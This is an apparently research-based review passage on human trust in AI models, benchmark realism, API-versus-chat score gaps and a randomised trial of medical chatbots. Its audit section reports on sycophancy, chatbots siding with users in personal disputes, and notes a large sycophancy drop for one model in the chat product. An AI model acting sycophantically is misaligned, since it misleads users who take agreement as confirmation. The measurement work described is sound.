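BERT also predicted that people would change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (an average probability of 46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, when a model gets a simple question about colours right, people tend not to raise their estimate of how well it would answer a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to change that estimate if it gets the colour question wrong.

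### Best at one threshold and worst at another

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to simulate people's beliefs about eight real models. They scored these beliefs with a *weighted accuracy*. For a question the model answers correctly, the score is the person's belief *b* that it would. For a question it gets wrong, the score is α × (1 − *b*), where α is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so the result is between 0 and 1.

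Each value of α corresponds to a threshold for using the model. Giving the model a question is worthwhile if the expected benefit, *b*, is greater than the expected loss, α × (1 − *b*), which happens when *b* is above α/(1 + α). The threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99, as it might be for medical advice. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
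| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

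The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. GPT-4 was still the best at 90%, and at 99% the gap between the highest and lowest scores was only 0.013, against 0.103 at 50%. Each score comes from 500 random pairs, and the researchers give no margins of error. If GPT-4 got a quarter of the questions wrong and beliefs about those questions varied with a standard deviation of ten percentage points (both invented figures), the margin on its score would be about 0.018 either way. But the scores at 99% fall fairly steadily as the models get better, which is less likely to be chance.

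A bigger problem is that the score at the 99% threshold barely reflects how many questions a model gets wrong. A wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. If a model gets a quarter of the questions wrong, those questions carry 97% of the weight, so the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about them. GPT-4's 0.379 means that people would give it about a 62% chance of being right on questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca's 0.392 means about 61%. A user could be slightly more confident in GPT-4's errors and still receive far fewer of them. And a user who requires 99% confidence wouldn't give GPT-4 a question they thought it had only a 62% chance of getting right.

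GPT-4's last place also partly results from the method. The survey didn't name any models, so the simulated user's only information about GPT-4 is whether it got one other question right. GPT-4 gets more questions right, so it raises her confidence more often, including her confidence about questions it will get wrong. This could happen to real users too, but they usually know which product they are using and have seen more than one answer.

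The survey did find cases of misplaced confidence. In one, the larger Llama-2 model correctly tracked the players' positions in a puzzle about a football match. People who saw a correct answer to this puzzle became more confident of a correct answer to another puzzle with almost the same wording, but Llama-2 got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also compared how well people judge models with how well they judge other people. When respondents were more confident that a person would answer correctly, that person was right more often. The relationship was less clear for language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises this as people doing well with humans and poorly with language models. This overstates the evidence, which covers only high-school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle, with answers from 15 people.

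### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these mistakes because they expect AI to find the same tasks difficult as humans do. They tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and the average adult got 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

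Participants who predicted ChatGPT's results lowered their estimate of its chances by about three points for every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong. Those who predicted a human's results lowered their estimates by six or seven points. Participants therefore expected human difficulty to matter less for ChatGPT than for a person, but it mattered even less than they expected. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

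In a second experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI. Half the problems were easy for people, and humans solved 78% of these while the AI solved 66%. The other half were hard for people, and humans solved 23% of them while the AI again solved 66%. After each decision, participants learned whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose a human or the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

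The best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants chose this plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the plan and 15% gave everything to the AI. Presenting the AI as human-like seems to have encouraged people to judge its ability as a whole rather than task by task.

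The mistake had a fairly small effect, since the best plan would solve 14.4 of the 20 final problems on average and giving everything to the AI would solve 13.2. It was also hard to discover. Even someone who divided the 30 easy problems evenly between human and AI would have estimated the true difference of 12 points with a standard error of about 16. Someone who gave most of them to the AI would have had even less evidence about how humans did. Some participants may therefore have had too little information to notice the mistake.

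People can trust a system too little for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that mostly gives good ones. Some were understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger. After the understandable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% after the stranger ones.

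A newer experiment found less sign of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

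Dreyfuss and Raux's first experiment measured beliefs after a single result, while Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay after ten results and a summary. The pattern of errors was also easy to see, because the diagrams appeared in order of complexity. People may not mind that an AI's abilities differ from a human's if they can tell where it will fail. In ordinary use, people don't see a chatbot's results sorted by the difficulty of the task.

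Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but only slightly. Someone who expected the tool to perform as it had in the demonstration, and wanted to maximise her winnings, would have bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, which gave them some reason to expect worse results, but that doesn't explain why their bids fell by only six cents when the tool's value fell by 20.

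### One assistant for three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the same slow response in an experiment on how trust carries over from one task to another. The 240 participants used what they believed was a single AI system to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted it to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. Each participant did all three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, participants decided whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

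Participants partly carried their estimates over to the next task. If one person finished a task with an estimate ten points higher than another's, her first estimate in the next task was three or four points higher. Two people who finished the first task 40 points apart would therefore start the second about 12 to 16 points apart, before seeing any of its answers.

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict. The participants believed they were using one system, and a system that is good at one task may well be good at others. Carrying over a third of the difference could even be a reasonable guess for someone with no other information. The guess becomes a problem if people don't correct it quickly enough.

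Participants corrected their estimates slowly. Before each task, the researchers asked them how their estimates would change after a right answer and after a wrong one, then used the replies to calculate how far each estimate should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The actual changes were about half that size. People may exaggerate how they would react to imagined events, so the true shortfall could be smaller.

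A participant whose estimate was 50 points higher had a little more than twice the odds of leaving the next question to the AI. Participants who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

Participants had ideal conditions for learning, since they saw the correct answer every time and the AI's accuracy differed extremely between tasks. Its 30% on grammar was worse than guessing, because the task was only to judge whether a sentence was correct. In real use, the differences are usually smaller and harder to notice. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported an earlier experiment in which people also expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

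Vafa and colleagues suggest that one could estimate people's beliefs after several answers by applying Bayes' rule to the data on single answers. If people update only half as fast as the rule requires, that calculation would exaggerate how much they learn. None of these later experiments repeats the comparison between weaker and stronger models. Dreyfuss and Raux used GPT-3.5, and in the other two 2026 experiments the researchers controlled the errors.

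### What people hand over in practice

People's actual choices about when to use AI are less orderly than in Vafa and colleagues' model, where people give an AI the questions they think it will answer correctly. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often they or others used it when given the chance. Actual use was significantly higher for 8 of 12 easy tasks, while the difference was significant for only 3 of 12 hard tasks. Almost nobody expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. Over a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

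Using AI for tasks like these adds easy questions to *h(x|f)*, which raises performance in use. It also gives users a long run of correct answers, which is little evidence of how well the AI handles harder work.

Data from real use suggest that people's choices often help models succeed. In its fourth Economic Index report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated how success varies with task length, measured by how long a person would need. On a fixed set of tasks from the research organisation METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours. In conversations from November 2025, the corresponding length was about 3.5 hours for requests through Anthropic's programming interface, which mostly come from businesses, and about 19 hours on the consumer site Claude.ai.

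Anthropic says Claude does better in use than on benchmarks partly because users bring tasks they are more confident will work. If so, people are choosing well on the whole, and the tasks they choose, *h(x|f)*, make the model look better than a benchmark does. Users also split long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way, which accounts for some of the difference.

One weakness of this measure is that Claude itself judged from the conversations whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. An error that neither the user nor Claude detected would probably count as a success, so the 19 hours may reflect over-trust as well as good choices.

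### Fewer errors or rarer ones

As models improve, they make fewer errors and can do more of what people expect of them. On a benchmark of long document-editing tasks, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, according to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). In the example with the two maths models, a third model that also got single-variable calculus right would deserve all the trust that people wrongly placed in model B.

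A user who comes to trust a model too much can still accept fewer errors than before if the model has become more accurate. Suppose she makes 1,000 requests to a model with a 10% error rate and catches half the errors, so she accepts 50 wrong answers. If the error rate falls to 1% and she stops checking, she accepts 10. She would accept more errors than before only if she used to catch more than 90% of them, or if she now made over 5,000 requests. Even with fewer errors, she could be worse off if the remaining ones are more serious or affect more important work.

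Gans's theory implies that as models improve, their errors will become rarer everywhere but no more evenly spread. He compares a model's knowledge to the pillars of a bridge, with errors more likely in the middle of a long span. If spans of two and eight metres alternate, the average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long ones. Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to one and four metres, but 80% of the way is still on the longer ones.

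Gans's model predicts that users will meet more failures than an average over the gaps suggests, and may therefore refuse a useful tool, which is the opposite of over-trust. This assumes that people's questions are spread evenly across the bridge. If most people ask ordinary questions that the language model covers well, they will see fewer failures than the average, as in the earlier example with 95% easy requests. Gans has no data on how people's questions are spread.

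*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents another theoretical model, in which a better AI can lead directly to worse results. A worker divides limited effort among projects that she does with an AI. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI improves their joint results. If she overrates it, she may cut her effort on each project so much that, over some range, improving the AI makes the results worse. If she underrates it, the results still improve, but more slowly. The paradox therefore occurs only when a user's effort falls faster than the AI's errors do, and Qi and Wang don't test how common such users are.

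If models could warn users of likely failures, users would have less to judge for themselves. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would pass. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except for the Claude models.

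*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* contains evidence for both views. Despite the rise to 71.5%, models still made severe errors on some tasks while doing surprisingly well on others, and the paper advises users to watch them closely. A user who gave the newest model the same work as the oldest would get far fewer bad documents. But Anthropic expects people to give Claude harder tasks as it improves. If the tasks become so hard that Claude fails as often as before, users will have to find its new weaknesses in work that is harder to check.

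## Chatbot benchmarks and real conversations

Researchers need records of real conversations to estimate *h(x|f)*, the mix of questions people bring to a particular model. Chatbot companies keep most of these records private. Two large collections are public, and in 2025 OpenAI published statistics on ChatGPT use without releasing the conversations.

### What people send

The first public collection, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), came from a public website that offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to agree that the researchers could publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 205,000 internet addresses. The second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations with 25 models. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), these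 conversations come from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens | 296 | 70 |
| Average number of turns | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |

A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, and a turn is one message with its reply. Some of the difference in length may come from language, because text in Russian or Chinese usually takes more tokens than the same text in English. Conversations and messages also vary widely in length. About 59% of WildChat conversations have a single turn, while 3.7% have more than ten. The standard deviation of message length is over five times the average, so a small number of very long messages must account for much of the text.

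In 62% of a sample of WildChat's English conversations, users asked for creative writing or help with writing. Analysis and explanation made up 14%, and coding, factual questions and maths 6% to 7% each. ChatGPT users ask for a different mix. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Nearly 80% fell into three categories. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives their shares as 29% for practical guidance, 24% for seeking information and 24% for writing. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change a text they had supplied.

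The two studies define writing differently, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between 62% and 24%. A free site that needs no account attracts particular kinds of users. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring the logs, found a cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry. Use also varies by product. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, whereas Chatterji and colleagues cite 33% for work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

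The mix of uses also changes quickly. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT conversations in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. The share of work-related messages fell from 47% to 27%, mostly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for. A breakdown of chatbot use therefore needs to include the product and date.

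### What benchmarks ask

Benchmarks rarely resemble any of these mixes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Four in ten included multiple-choice questions, and 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key. Only 17% drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks.

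Questions borrowed from exams can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems doesn't predict how it will handle large numbers.

Exam questions are also clear and correctly framed, which real requests often aren't. It is hard to say how often people send vague messages, partly because researchers tend to remove them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, analyses 100,000 WildChat conversations after excluding those tagged "unclassifiable", which include messages too ambiguous to categorise.

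*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 requests that are clear but contain a mistake, mainly from technical forums and how-to articles. In one, a user asks how to read XML, a structured file format, with regular expressions, a text-search technique that easily breaks on it. A helpful reply would point this out and recommend a program made for XML. Models overwhelmingly chose the helpful reply when it was one of several options, but consistently failed to write it themselves. A multiple-choice benchmark would therefore overstate how well they handle confused users. But XYBench was built to contain many such requests, so it can't show how common they are in real use.

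### Climate questions

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared a benchmark with real questions about climate. The benchmark, ClimaQA, had 3,083 questions that language models had generated from graduate-level textbooks. The real questions were the first messages of 1,706 climate conversations in WildChat and 1,331 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, plus 3,033 questions that members of the French public had asked ClimateQ&A, a specialised chatbot.

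A language model then labelled each question by topic, what the person wanted and the form of answer they expected. It could give up to three labels of each type, in order of relevance. When it gave three, the first counted for half of the question, the second for a third and the last for a sixth.

Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of real questions. Climate policy made up around 15% of real questions and almost none of the benchmark. Looking up facts accounted for 60% of the benchmark but only about 20% of real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users mostly expected paragraphs or lists, whereas the benchmark mostly called for a value, a short statement or a choice between options. The differences in purpose and answer format remained when Liu and colleagues compared only the questions about atmospheric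 science, so the choice of topics doesn't explain them.

ClimaQA tests graduate-level science, as intended, but a high score is not evidence that a chatbot gives good advice on insulating a house. Liu and colleagues studied only one benchmark, so their results may not apply to climate benchmarks in general. Their findings about real use are better supported, because the mix of topics was nearly the same in all three sources, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M may differ a lot overall and still have a similar mix of topics within one subject.

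ClimaQA has almost no policy questions, so giving them more weight wouldn't fix it. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing new questions from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose topics match users' topics fairly well (0.82 to 0.88). That would widen the range of topics, but a tester would still have to add requests for advice and writing.

### The same prompts through two routes

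A benchmark with the right questions may still test a different product from the one people use. Researchers usually send questions through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their software query a model directly. Most people use a chat product such as the ChatGPT website, where the company adds hidden instructions and may add filters, web search and memory of past chats.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interface to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of their nine benchmarks were standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which they cut from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three tested for social bias, reliable knowledge and *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user. The sycophancy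 test used pairs of personal disputes, with the moral roles reversed in the second of each pair, and measured how often a system took the writer's side in both.

The researchers ran every prompt five times by each route between March and May 2026. They opened a new browser and a new chat each time, turned off memory, and used the same network and subscription plan for each company. They turned off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. They sent both versions of a prompt within seconds of each other to make an update between them unlikely. They scored all the answers with a single procedure, whose scores matched those of human checkers on 98.7% of the 1,280 answers the checkers reviewed.

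Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat product, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6 points. All seven systems did worse in the chat product, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). For a system that is right 90% of the time through the API, a drop of 3.4 points would mean about a third more wrong answers.

The chat products were also less consistent than the API. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat products, a difference of 2.1 points. The gap was widest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, at 5.6 points, and narrowest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.7.

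The differences were much larger on particular tests than in the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on sycophancy in the chat product, which is worrying because users may take its agreement as confirmation and trust it too much. Some systems did better in the chat product, and a few pairs swapped places in the ranking.

| Test and system | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
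| Social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Common-sense reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The systems ranked similarly through the API and the chat product when their scores were far apart. On the knowledge test, where scores ran from 12% to 63%, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96. On a general exam where every system scored between 92% and 96%, it was only 0.11. A one-point lead on an API leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence of which system is better in the chat product.

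Wang and colleagues compare the 4.6-point gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking with an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API, and liken using the chat product to going back a version. The comparison is a little overstated because the 4.5-point average counts differences in either direction. A benchmark on which the older model won would also raise the average, so the gain from upgrading may be smaller.

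The researchers tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour through the API. Adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly lowered consistency to about the level of the chat products, but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons.

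The audit's main limitation is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that both routes lead to the same version of a model. Wang and colleagues matched the versions as closely as they could using product names and documentation. If a company ran a cheaper version in its chat product, the gap would come from the model rather than from anything added around it. Someone trying to close the gap would need to know the cause, but either way, the published score overstates the performance users get.

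The audit also doesn't measure the chat products as most people use them, with search and memory on. Search might well raise accuracy on factual questions, and memory could make a system more sycophantic or more helpful. The researchers also used short benchmark questions, so the gap in long conversations could be larger or smaller.

### Polite customers

Long conversations are expensive to test because someone has to play the user, so developers often give that job to a second language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations for each task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent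 was always GPT-5.2.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one. The table compares people with one simulator, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
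| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators tend to give their name, email address, order number and order date in the first message. A person might just ask for help with a return, so the agent has to work out what else it needs to know. When something goes wrong, people are more likely to complain, while simulators politely try another way. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success rate.

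The explanation makes sense, but the experiment didn't vary politeness and completeness separately. One simulator, UserLM-8b, gave almost twice as many details, such as order numbers, as people did, yet the agent did worse with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's trouble following the role-play instructions. If so, a simulator can make the agent's score too low as well as too high.

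τ-bench's scoring also accounts for some of the uncertainty. It marks a task as successful only if the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. People judged 71% of the "failed" conversations to be successes, and a third of the "successful" ones to be failures or only partly successful. From these figures, people would have put the overall success rate at about 68%, not far from the official 63.6%, but they agreed with the official result in only slightly more than half of the conversations. Some of the failures with real people may have been customers who accepted a different solution.

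Using a language model to judge satisfaction doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale's length. Making a simulator more realistic by instruction isn't easy either. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the findings made GPT-5-mini more like people in some respects but less like them overall.

Unlike real customers, people paid to play them don't lose any money if the return fails, so the true difference in patience may be greater. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. That seems a sensible use of a limited budget.

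### Why copying real traffic is not enough

Taking questions from logs of real conversations could make benchmarks more realistic, but every log omits some people. Liu and colleagues warn that users who agree to share their conversations may not be typical. OpenAI's sample excludes users who opted out of sharing messages for training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in, as well as banned accounts and deleted conversations. The excluded conversations probably include some of the most serious ones.

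The public logs are also getting old. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later and larger release of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but discards everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in traffic that was mostly not conversation. The remaining conversations are with models much weaker than today's. Some users may have avoided tasks they thought those models would fail but would give to a chatbot now.

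Even if a log of conversations is perfect, a random sample from it can miss rare cases. About 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 19. If, hypothetically, one message in 10,000 came from someone describing a medical emergency, about nine in ten samples of that size would contain none. Testers enrich medical test sets with rare cases for the same reason.

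Chatbot Arena gets its questions from visitors, and these questions cover some concepts better than others. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) measured this coverage using patterns of activity inside a language model. Step-by-step maths was among the best covered concepts, while checking factual accuracy and refusing inappropriate requests were among the worst.

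A test built from real questions can still be unrealistic, because the tester decides how to filter and score them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, had two trained coders rate what 16 benchmarks measured. The coders gave Chatbot Arena some credit for testing how models handle unclear requests and longer conversations, but gave Arena-Hard, which filters questions from the same site, no credit for either. None of the 16 measured whether an answer helps the user check it, although a user who can check an answer has much less need to trust it.

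An open-ended request also has no answer key. An expert, or another language model that makes its own errors, has to judge whether a letter to a landlord is good. Multiple-choice tests can be scored without this judgment, which is one good reason they remain popular.

### A score for each kind of request

Testers can keep the precision of a balanced test and still estimate performance in real use by reporting a score for each kind of request and an overall score weighted by how often users make each kind.

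The table applies this to two imaginary systems, with 200 test questions of each kind. The shares are those of ChatGPT in the 2025 study, and the error rates are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of use | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 6% | 4% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Writing | 24% | 3% | 2% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 15% | 12% |
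| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 10% | 40% |
| Everything else | 16.9% | 8% | 7% |
| **All kinds counted equally** | | **8.7%** | **12.2%** |
| **Weighted by use** | | **7.0%** | **6.0%** |

System A is better if all kinds of request count equally, and system B is better if they are weighted by use. The weighted score is closer to what users as a whole would experience, but it doesn't show that B gets four in ten personal questions wrong. After months of getting good recipes and emails from B, a user who asked it for advice about her marriage would understandably trust it too much.

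The table also shows why scores need margins of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The one-point difference in the weighted scores has a margin of error of roughly two points either way, so it could easily be chance. The 30-point difference on personal questions is unlikely to be chance, because B's error rate on those questions has a margin of only about 7 points.

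The weights are accurate only for the mix of uses recorded in the log they come from. If ten percentage points of use moved from writing to seeking information, about as much as happened in one year, system A's weighted error rate would rise from 7.0% to 7.7% without any change in the system. A company that mainly wants help with programming should use its own weights instead of the published ones, but it can do this only if the developer publishes a separate score for each type of use.

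*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) goes further and proposes reporting results separately for each type of user, goal and setting, because any average can hide serious failures for a particular group. But dividing the table's six kinds of request between five groups of users would leave only 40 questions in each cell, and an error rate of 40% would then have a margin of about 15 percentage points either way. Testers therefore have to choose which divisions matter most, and frequency is a poor guide. A wrong answer to someone in distress may do more harm than a hundred badly written emails, so a rare kind of request can deserve its own row even when it barely changes the weighted score.

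## Medical advice from chatbots: a randomised trial

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they ask a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

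In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people make that decision. They gave the same medical cases to chatbots alone, to people using those chatbots and to people using other sources, to compare a chatbot's medical knowledge with its benefit to users.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Each scenario also described the person's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details. The doctors revised the texts until they agreed on the right level of care, which could be self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't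 know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group of 340 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another 343 used Meta's Llama 3, and 314 used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website.

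Each person worked through one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each one, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| | Models alone | People using a chatbot | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
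| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. It fits the published finding that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For the level of care, Bean and colleagues report 43.0% for all four groups combined, and their test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within about two percentage points of the control group.

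The published tests treat a person's two responses as independent, which makes the results look a little too certain. The difference in naming medical conditions would still be about four standard errors if each person counted only once. The result for the level of care is less precise, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm of a few percentage points.

The two rows also have different explanations. When the models had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition almost every time, so most of the shortfall in identifying conditions arose when people used them. But the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time (guessing would give 20%), so even with perfect communication, more than four in ten of those decisions would have been wrong.

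### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the chatbot made its suggestions and how much afterwards.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
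| The user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points by the end of the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's answer. So even when a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of users named one.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the chatbot little room to suggest another cause.

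Two conversations about the student's headache show how much one detail can matter. Bean and colleagues report that both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. A Reuters report, carried as Newsmax's *Study* (2026), adds that only the user sent to hospital had described the "worst headache ever".

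The second user left out a fact that was in the scenario, but GPT-4o's advice to lie down was bad even given what the user had told it. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache began.

The chatbots also made other errors. In two of the 30 conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, they gave too much weight to a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some users recovered from such mistakes. One user, who had the kidney stone scenario, corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

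The later loss occurred when users had to choose from several suggestions. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. This isn't surprising, since people who could tell the conditions apart by their descriptions would have had less need to ask.

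The scoring probably exaggerates this loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong conditions were not penalised, so a longer list was more likely to be marked correct. A user who copied out every suggestion would have scored about 69%, much better than the control group, but might not have understood any better what was wrong.

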